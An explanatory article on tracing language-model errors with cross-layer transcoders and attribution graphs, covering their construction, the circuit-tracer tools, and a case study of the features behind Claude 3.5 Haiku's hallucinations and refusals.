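# Tracing the origin of language-model errors with cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

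## What it means to find where a model's error comes from

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside such networks, and it can be used to explain a particular mistake. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method suited to this in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of a language model, substituted it for that part, and drew a graph of the steps that led to one particular answer. A researcher can follow the graph backwards from a wrong answer and look for the step where the error arose. It is difficult to establish how closely that step matches one in the original model, and much of the debate about the method concerns this question.

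Suppose someone asks a model which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. It was Oasis, but the model names another band. The wrong answer alone doesn't reveal what caused the error. The model may never have stored the fact in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights may hold the fact, but a step that should have retrieved it failed. Or the model may have retrieved "Oasis", but something else in the computation outweighed it.

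In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to use behaviour alone to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to retrieve. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave a model the passage leading up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question at the end of the passage. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right. Then they asked about the fact without the passage in four ways, two of them with the relation reversed, and counted it as known only if the model passed all four. Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but this difference vanished when the models could choose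 from a list of answers, which would be odd if the facts were absent.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four out of four. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so models may well lack obscure facts from elsewhere entirely. Still, on this benchmark, missing facts can explain only a small share of the frontier models' errors.

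*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) narrows the failure down to the first token of the answer, a token being a word or a piece of one. In many of the errors it examines, the model starts with the wrong token but completes the right answer when given the correct start. The correct start gives away part of the answer, which might explain this result, but a control partly addresses that concern. Models continued correct starts more confidently than incorrect ones of the same answer type and prior probability, even when the correct start was not among their own top candidates.

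Information in the prompt can also override a fact stored in the weights. If a user tells a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital, and the model answers "London", its weights may still encode Warsaw as the capital. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares how a range of models resolve such conflicts, and finds that rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose can substantially change how much a model relies on each source. Whether "London" is an error depends on the task, because people who put new facts in a prompt usually want the model to use them.

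All of this evidence is behavioural. It can show that a fact was probably in the model, but not at which step the fact was lost.

### Where an error shows and where it arises

A mistake often becomes visible somewhere other than where it arose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A faulty line can look sensible given the lines above it, and the contradiction may appear only further down. A checker that reads forwards and stops at the first line it rejects will then identify the wrong line as the source of the error.

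Their own method also checks whether each line can support the one that follows. On a structured addition task, with Llama 3.3 70B as the checking model, their method scored 98.4% on the shortest problems, compared with 99.4% for a forward-only method. On the longest problems, theirs scored 56.5% and the forward-only method 46.6%. Both scores on the longest problems are low, but their method's lead there is consistent with errors passing through several lines before they become visible. The last step is a repair test, which rewrites a suspect line and checks whether the later errors disappear.

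The same distinction applies inside the network. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) studied models on synthetic grade-school mathematics using probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal state. It reported that wrong solutions stemmed mainly from internal states that marked a quantity as needed, or as ready to compute, when it was not. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model had written the first step of its solution. This is good evidence that an error can exist before it appears in the text, but weaker evidence about what causes the error, because a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses.

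The origin of an error can be defined causally as the earliest step that went wrong and whose correction would have produced the right answer. Producing the right answer is not enough by itself, because a change can do that without fixing the original fault. For example, boosting "Oasis" just before the output would always correct the Boardwalk answer, whatever had caused the error. To judge whether a step went wrong, a researcher has to know what it was for, so the steps must be ones a person can interpret.

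The definition is hard to apply to some errors. If the fact is missing, there may be no faulty step, only one that lacked the information it needed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so an error may have no single earliest step.

### From the prompt to the answer

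Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

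$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. A wrong answer becomes visible here, as a high logit on the wrong token.

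Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream's final state is the original token vector plus everything the layers contributed. This makes tracing feasible, because one can measure how much each contribution raised the wrong token's logit. But each contribution also depends on earlier ones, and the main work is tracing that dependence.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones and gives each a weight. Its OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the positions that received weight. In the Boardwalk question, a head at the last token might put most of its weight on "Boardwalk" and copy what earlier layers had computed there. The head could cause an error by weighting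 the wrong word or by copying the wrong content from the right one.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry (classically, one that sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the middle vector are the MLP's neurons. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. For a question like the one about the Boardwalk, the MLPs are therefore an obvious place to look.

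### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons each represent roughly one concept, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. If a polysemantic neuron is active just before a wrong answer, we cannot tell from its activity alone which of those concepts it was responding to.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. The idea is that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but far more at nearly right angles. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons have been observed, but they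 may have other causes, since theoretical work has shown that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each concept separately.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that takes a vector $h$ from inside the model, re-expresses it as a much longer vector $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

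$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector, the first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises activity in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Features often turn out to respond to one recognisable concept, which is more than one can say for most neurons.

Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders with the same design and training data but different random seeds often share fewer than half their features. So a feature is one usable way of dividing up what the model represents, and a second training run may divide it differently.

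### From describing a state to imitating a computation

For tracing an error, autoencoders have a more specific drawback. They decompose a state, meaning the contents of the stream or of an MLP's output at one point, but don't show how the model got from one state to the next. A researcher might find a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP and another feature just after it, and want to know whether the first drives the second. This is hard to determine because each feature typically involves a great many of the MLP's neurons, and every neuron has its own nonlinearity. An experiment on a single sentence may show that the Polish-surname feature matters there, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether the first feature is sometimes active without the second.

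The case comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, who took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder looks almost exactly like a sparse autoencoder, with a wide layer of features that are mostly inactive. The difference is in the target. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

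$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

It is thus a stand-in for the computation itself. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature becomes on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activity. Now the route from one feature to another is short. Along the direct path at a single token position, feature $i$ in one layer contributes

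$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$ in a later layer, where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the first and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the second. The product in brackets depends only on the transcoders' weights and is the same for every prompt. Only the activity $z_i(x)$ changes. When the path runs through an attention head, the head's attention weight and its OV circuit enter as further factors.

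The fixed part is informative even without a prompt. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary entries would activate it most directly and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They read it as a feature for European surnames, mainly Polish ones. (The ending -chenko is Ukrainian and -oglu is Turkish, so even a fairly clean feature leaves room for argument about its label.)

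Transcoders would be of little use if their features were harder to interpret than an autoencoder's. To check, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, shuffled them, and judged each without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. With samples of that size, the difference is too small to favor either method, but transcoders only had to match autoencoders, since only transcoders make the computation traceable. The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters, so it remained unclear how well the approach would work on much larger ones.

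Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs of the language model under study, called the underlying model, gives a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how tokens and features contribute to an output on one prompt. Researchers build the graph from a version of the replacement model that they adjust to match the underlying model on that prompt.

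Researchers disagree about how useful an attribution graph is for finding the source of an error. Ameisen and colleagues call their approach indirect and hold that a graph supplies hypotheses, which researchers must then test by perturbing the underlying model. Others work without a transcoder and intervene directly on the underlying model, changing the activity of its heads and MLPs and measuring the effect on the answer. A third approach builds the graph from the model's own neurons, or from per-layer transcoders that each reproduce a single MLP, which avoids having to train a cross-layer transcoder. The most sceptical view is that a transcoder may reach the right output through steps the underlying model never takes, in which case the step identified as the origin of an error may exist only in the transcoder.

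## How the replacement model and the attribution graph are built

Ameisen and colleagues took most of their measurements on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the same procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### The cross-layer transcoder

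The transcoder has one layer of features for each MLP in the underlying model. (For 18L that makes 17, because its first layer has no MLP.) The features of layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $h'_\ell$, and their activities are

$$z_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, h'_\ell).$$

Each row of the matrix $E_\ell$ is the encoder vector of one feature. Multiplying the stream by $E_\ell$ gives every feature a raw score, called its preactivation. The JumpReLU function sets a preactivation to zero if it falls below a positive threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This removes weak activity, which is often a response to something unrelated to the feature's main concept.

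So far this resembles the single-layer transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues. The difference lies in the output. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one, so a feature in layer 3 of the 17-layer transcoder has 15 of them. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all the features at or before that layer write to it:

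$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, z_k,$$

where the columns of $D_{k\to\ell}$ are the decoder vectors that lead from layer $k$ to layer $\ell$.

One reason for this design is that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so information written early would become relatively small unless later layers kept amplifying it. Separate transcoders for each layer would represent that amplification as a series of near-identical features, one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature that writes to all of those layers, which makes the resulting graph much shorter. But if the underlying model does amplify the information layer by layer, the shorter graph has a different structure from the computation it is meant to explain.

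Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the reconstruction error, summed over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\|^2,$$

where $y_\ell$ is the true MLP output. The second is a penalty on activity:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|d_{\ell,i}\|\, z_{\ell,i}\right).$$

Here $d_{\ell,i}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The penalty includes the length of $d_{\ell,i}$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking a feature's activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate.

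The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one. The simpler penalty from the previous section, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, keeps rising in proportion to activity, so training pushes even useful features below the activity that would give the best reconstruction. With tanh, the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes more active, so it comes closer to counting how many features are active. A research update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports that replacing the simpler penalty with tanh gave autoencoders a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

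The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. The better-known findings come from Haiku, so they depend on the less accurate transcoder.

The choice of activation function does not seem to be critical. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that reviewed replications of the method, trained transcoders on GPT-2 and found that JumpReLU, ordinary ReLU and TopK (which keeps only the $K$ most active features) were all reasonable choices. JumpReLU did best in cross-layer transcoders but needed careful tuning, and with poor settings many features never activated.

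The memory and computing time needed for training are a bigger obstacle. The decoder matrices take up most of the memory, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

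### Running the model on features alone

Once the transcoder is trained, the researchers can run the replacement model. Attention works as usual, but each layer adds the reconstruction $\hat y_\ell$ to the residual stream instead of the MLP output $y_\ell$.

Running the replacement model is a harder test of the transcoder than the training loss. During training, every encoder reads the underlying model's residual stream, which the transcoder's errors at earlier layers don't affect. In the replacement model, those reconstruction errors distort the stream, so later features receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the errors can compound.

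Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most probable next token matched the underlying model's. With the largest 18L transcoder, the two tokens matched about 50% of the time. The test prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. The researchers kept only tokens that the underlying model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

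Barez and colleagues cite the result as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, without mentioning the selection. The selection excludes confident predictions, which are easy tokens on which the replacement model would probably agree more often, so the figure may understate agreement on ordinary text. It also excludes every token that the underlying model got wrong. This is a serious gap for tracing errors, because a replacement model could match half of the correct predictions and still reproduce few of the mistakes.

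When the replacement model and the underlying model predict different tokens, there is little point in studying how the replacement model reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't build their graphs from this version.

### Making the replacement match on one prompt

Researchers can correct the replacement model for a single prompt. They first run the underlying model on that prompt and record its internal activations. They then use these to build the local replacement model, which differs from the full replacement model in two ways.

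The first change is to add the reconstruction errors back. At every layer and token position, the researchers compute

$$\epsilon_\ell = y_\ell - \hat y_\ell$$

and add it to the transcoder's output as a constant. The sum is then exactly the true MLP output.

The second change is to freeze each head's attention pattern (its full set of attention weights) and the normalization denominators at their recorded values. In normalization, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before passing it to an attention or MLP part. With both held constant, the graph can show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended there.

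The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the underlying model exactly. Both models start from the same token embeddings, so the first layer reads the same stream in both. The corrected output of that layer is also the same, so the second layer again reads the same stream, and so on up to the logits.

The match holds however good or bad the transcoder is, so it provides no evidence about mechanism. Suppose a transcoder's features never activate. Its reconstruction is then zero everywhere, and the error term $\epsilon_\ell$ is the entire MLP output. The local replacement model still matches the underlying model perfectly, although the transcoder explains none of the computation.

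A small error term would be more encouraging, but it would not establish mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the local replacement model and the underlying model compute the answer by the same steps. A program that adds two numbers and one that multiplies them both return 4 when given 2 and 2, and only another input, such as 2 and 3, shows the difference. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison with a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. If someone changes a feature in the local replacement model, the error terms stay at the values recorded for the original prompt, whereas the MLPs of the underlying model would respond to the change. The two models can then give different results, and the size of that difference is evidence about mechanistic faithfulness.

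Because the match is exact, the graph fully accounts for the underlying model's actual logits, and whatever the transcoder failed to capture appears in the graph as error.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt, as the vector that enters the first layer.
- A feature node stands for one feature at one token position, provided that the feature is active there.
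- An error node stands for the reconstruction error $\epsilon_\ell$ at one layer and one position.
- An output node stands for the logit of one candidate next token.

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. Embedding nodes have no incoming edges because the prompt is given, and error nodes have none because no one knows what produced the part of the computation that the transcoder missed. There are usually several output nodes. In the version of the method that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes, the graph includes the most probable tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

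The weight of an edge is the amount that the source directly adds to the target. To derive it, start from the target. Feature $t$ has encoder vector $e_t$, so its preactivation is

$$p_t = e_t \cdot x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the stream it reads, after normalization. Everything in $x_t$ began as a vector that something wrote into the residual stream, namely a token embedding, a decoder vector multiplied by its feature's activity, or an error term. Some of these vectors were written at the target's own token position and stayed there. Attention heads carried others over from earlier positions.

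The second route is normally complicated because the attention weights depend on the stream. Once they are frozen, each head multiplies the vector at the earlier position by its fixed OV matrix and by a fixed attention weight. Frozen normalization is division by a constant. So whatever source $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ arrives at the target multiplied by a fixed matrix, $J_{s\to t}^{\ell}$.

This matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the target's input with respect to what the source wrote. It sums the contributions of all routes from the source to the target. A route contributes an identity matrix for each layer where the information stays in the stream, and an attention weight times an OV matrix for each head it passes through. No route passes through another feature, because the calculation treats MLP outputs as constants too. Influence through an intermediate feature appears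 in the graph as two edges.

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers before the target reads the stream, so the edge weight sums over them:

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t^{\top}\, J_{s\to t}^{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

The edge weight is the source's activity times its decoder vectors, passed through the frozen Jacobian and dotted with the target's encoder vector. If the source writes to only one layer, no attention head is involved, and normalization is left out, the formula reduces to the product $z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$ from the previous section. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces the product of activity and decoder vectors. For an output node, Hanna and Ameisen replace the encoder vector with the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary, so the edges measure how much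 the source raises the token's logit relative to the average logit.

Because nothing else writes to the stream, adding up the contributions of all sources recovers the whole preactivation:

$$p_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues write this sum without the factor $z_s$, but their definition of an edge includes it. Many transcoders also have bias terms, which add a constant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity, with per-layer transcoders, for models that take images as well as text. The identity is exact, unlike the gradient-based estimates of edges in some earlier work on circuits, but only for the local replacement model with attention and normalization frozen.

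In practice, the software finds all the edges into a target node with one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, without computing the Jacobian for each pair of nodes. It places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the stream, and the backward pass gives the gradient at every earlier layer and position. Multiplying this gradient by what each source wrote there yields the edges. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of target nodes. Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and building one took from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

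### A small graph worked through

Real attribution graphs are too large to check by hand, so this example uses a small one with one token embedding, one error node, two features (A and B), and one output logit. Each column of the table below lists what one target node receives.

| Source | To feature A | To feature B | To the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.6 | 0.5 | – |
| Error node | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
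| Feature A | – | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Feature B | – | – | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The preactivation of A is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. If that is above A's threshold, JumpReLU leaves it unchanged and A has activity 2.0. The edge from A to B has weight 1.2, or 0.6 per unit of A's activity. The embedding adds 0.5 and the error node adds 0.3, so B also reaches 2.0. B then adds 3.0 to the logit, or 1.5 per unit of its activity, and the other two sources bring the logit to 4.0.

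Suppose the logit belongs to the wrong band in the Boardwalk question. B is the largest direct contributor, so a researcher would look there first. But more than half of B's input came from A, so the researcher would look next at A, and then at the token, which supplied most of A's input.

A single edge can understate how much a node matters. A adds only 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing it from the local replacement model would also lower B from 2.0 to 0.8. If B's threshold is below 0.8, B's contribution falls from 3.0 to 1.2. Adding the error node's 0.5 gives a logit of 1.7, a loss of 2.3. If B's threshold is 1.0, B switches off and only the error node's 0.5 remains. Edge weights describe the original prompt, so they don't show when a change is large enough to push a feature across its threshold.

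The error node contributes 0.4 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.5 to the logit, but it has no incoming edges, so we cannot trace these contributions any further back. If the original mistake happened in the part of the MLP that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, this graph cannot show it.

The arithmetic also doesn't show which step was wrong. If A responds to nightclubs and B promotes the names of Manchester bands, both may have worked properly, and the fault may be that no feature for Oasis became active. To judge that, a researcher needs to know what the features represent.

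### Labelling features and grouping them

Ameisen and colleagues labelled features mostly by hand. They looked at the passages of text on which each feature was active, the tokens whose logits it directly raised or lowered, and the features it was connected to. Features in early layers were usually the easiest to label, because many respond to one particular word. Many features in late layers were also easy, because they promote one particular output, and the researchers labelled these "say X". Features in the middle layers tended to be more abstract and took more work. The researchers sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

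Human labels can also be wrong. Two-digit addition is a rare case where researchers can check a feature's label, because they can plot how the feature responds to every possible problem. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from text examples alone. No comparable check exists for a feature that seems to represent, say, harmful requests, so its label deserves less confidence.

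The size of the graph is another difficulty, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers first prune it, by default keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

Many of those nodes do much the same thing, so the researchers combine them into supernodes. In their example, 18L is given the name of a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and continues with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treated them as one supernode.

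After grouping, the graph is readable. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". Surprisingly, the word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

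Researchers use their judgement to group features into supernodes for each prompt, so two researchers could group the same graph differently. Ameisen and colleagues wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also included polysemantic features when one of their meanings fitted. In a graph for the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Michael Jordan contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Including it is defensible because it was active on his name and contributed to the answer, but the label makes the group look more uniform than it is.

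The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the share of each target group member's input that comes from the source group. Members that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies show these averages, usually for a few groups that the researchers found interesting. The diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that activate when the prompt is a maths problem.

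Researchers could use this freedom to adjust the groups until an experiment came out well. Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by fixing labels and groups before they measure the effect of changing any feature. This helps with the experiments on a given graph, but it doesn't address how they chose which graphs to publish. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

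Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors or their connections, but found that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work. The technique takes a finished graph as input, so any fault in the graph carries over to the clusters.

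### The open-source tools

At first, outsiders could browse Anthropic's published graphs but had no public code for making their own. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of a library called circuit-tracer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. Visitors can enter a prompt, get a graph, label and group its nodes, and share the result without writing code.

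Much of the later work outside Anthropic relies on these tools. Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia by the time they wrote their review of replications. Alternatives include a library from the research group EleutherAI and an internal version at the company Goodfire.

The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes a model and a set of already trained transcoders, computes the attribution graph, prunes it, and displays it in the interface that Ameisen and colleagues designed. It can also set any feature to a new value and show how the model's output changes. It does not train transcoders, so its users depend on the ones that others have released. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a later open library, both trains cross-layer transcoders and computes graphs from them.

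This dependence has shaped what people study. The first release of *circuit-tracer* supported two small models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. By version 0.5.0, according to its PyPI page, it also supported the Qwen 3 family up to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 up to 27 billion and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model. But cross-layer transcoders were available only for the two original models and OpenAI's, while those listed for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 are all per-layer. A result from outside Anthropic may therefore rest on per-layer transcoders rather than the cross-layer kind this section describes, even if the graph looks the same.

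As a test, Hanna and colleagues repeated one of the best-known examples from the Haiku study. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph shows features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Hanna and colleagues found similar Texas features in Gemma 2 with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features, and found California features with a similar question about Oakland. They then multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activity. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to about 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the Texas features can affect which capital the model names, but because the changes were very large, it is weaker evidence of how much those features contribute at their normal strength.

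The library can also build a graph from the difference between two logits, which is especially useful for tracing errors. A graph built from the wrong answer's logit alone shows why that logit was high, but not why the right answer's logit was lower. In the Boardwalk case, one would subtract the logit for "Oasis" from the logit for the band the model named. A feature that promotes all bands equally would then largely cancel out, and the strongest direct edges would come from whatever favoured the wrong band over the right one.

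## Hallucination: why a model answers about a name it does not know

Lindsey and colleagues treat each attribution graph as a hypothesis about one output, which they then test on the underlying model. They think finding the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it. A probe can check a mechanism that someone already suspects, but mechanisms will become harder to guess as models become more capable. They report that when the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two. They say many of their results surprised them, although they did not formally register their expectations in advance.

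Lindsey and colleagues' strongest example of tracing errors is their study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku hallucinates, or makes up false information in reply to a question. Their attribution graphs suggested a specific mechanism, and by changing the features involved, they could make Haiku invent an answer where it had refused to give one, and refuse where it had invented one.

### Refusal as the default

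A language model first learns to predict text, and guessing is reasonable for that task. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is an invented name, but a sentence that starts this way almost always goes on to name a sport. Developers later fine-tune the model to act as an assistant, which discourages such guesses. When a user asked for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

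A text predictor tends to guess, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for what stops it. They built a graph for the first word of the apology, "I", and found two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports promote the name of a sport. In the other, which has the stronger effect, a group of features labelled "can't answer" promotes the apology. In other texts, these features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to reply.

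The "can't answer" features received direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku refuses questions by default. A group of "unknown name" features also promoted refusal. These features received input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, so Haiku seems to treat any name as unfamiliar until something counteracts this.

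If that is right, something must switch the refusal off whenever Haiku gives a useful answer. The researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Every "can't answer" feature was either inactive or weaker than it had been for Batkin. They traced the inputs to these features and found that features for known entities and known answers were inhibiting them. The inhibiting features received input from features related to Michael Jordan.

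### Switching the refusal on and off

If known-answer features suppress the refusal, as in the proposed circuit, activating them artificially should make Haiku answer a question about Batkin, who doesn't exist. Haiku did answer, naming an apparently random sport (one of its answers was chess).

The reverse experiment gave a weaker result. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These replies suggest uncertainty, but they are quite different from the apology Haiku gave when asked about Batkin. The result may have been weaker because "Basketball" also had support from features for Jordan, which promoted basketball in particular, and from the word "sport" in the question, which promoted sports in general.

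In another experiment, activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan unexpectedly did not produce a refusal. Perhaps the known-answer features were still strong enough to prevent one, but the result shows that the "unknown name" features are not sufficient on their own.

Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to produce an interesting effect. As with the Texas features in Gemma 2, it is therefore unclear how much the features contribute at their usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

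### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The researchers induced the hallucination about Batkin, but they also studied one that Haiku produced without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Haiku responded that it could not confidently name a paper by him. The "can't answer" features were active, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were. When the researchers activated those known-answer features, Haiku made up a paper for Batson too, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

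In the question about Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually refused to name a paper.

On this account, the error arises before Haiku selects a title. Recognising Karpathy's name switches off the refusal, even though Haiku lacks the answer to this question. Once the refusal is off, a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess. Someone who examined only the title selection would find a sensible association between Karpathy and deep learning and miss the earlier fault.

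The best-tested link in the chain is the one from the known-answer features to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues increased these features for Batkin and Batson and reduced them for Jordan and Karpathy. The output moved in the expected direction in all four cases, though only sometimes for Jordan. The idea that refusal is the default has less support, because it extrapolates from connections in the graphs of a few prompts to every conversation Haiku might have.

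The link between Karpathy's name and the known-answer features is also partly an inference. The questions about him and Batson differ only in the name, so the rest of the wording can't explain why these features were active for one and not the other. But the features could have responded either to Karpathy's fame or to something Haiku may have learned about the papers he did write, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

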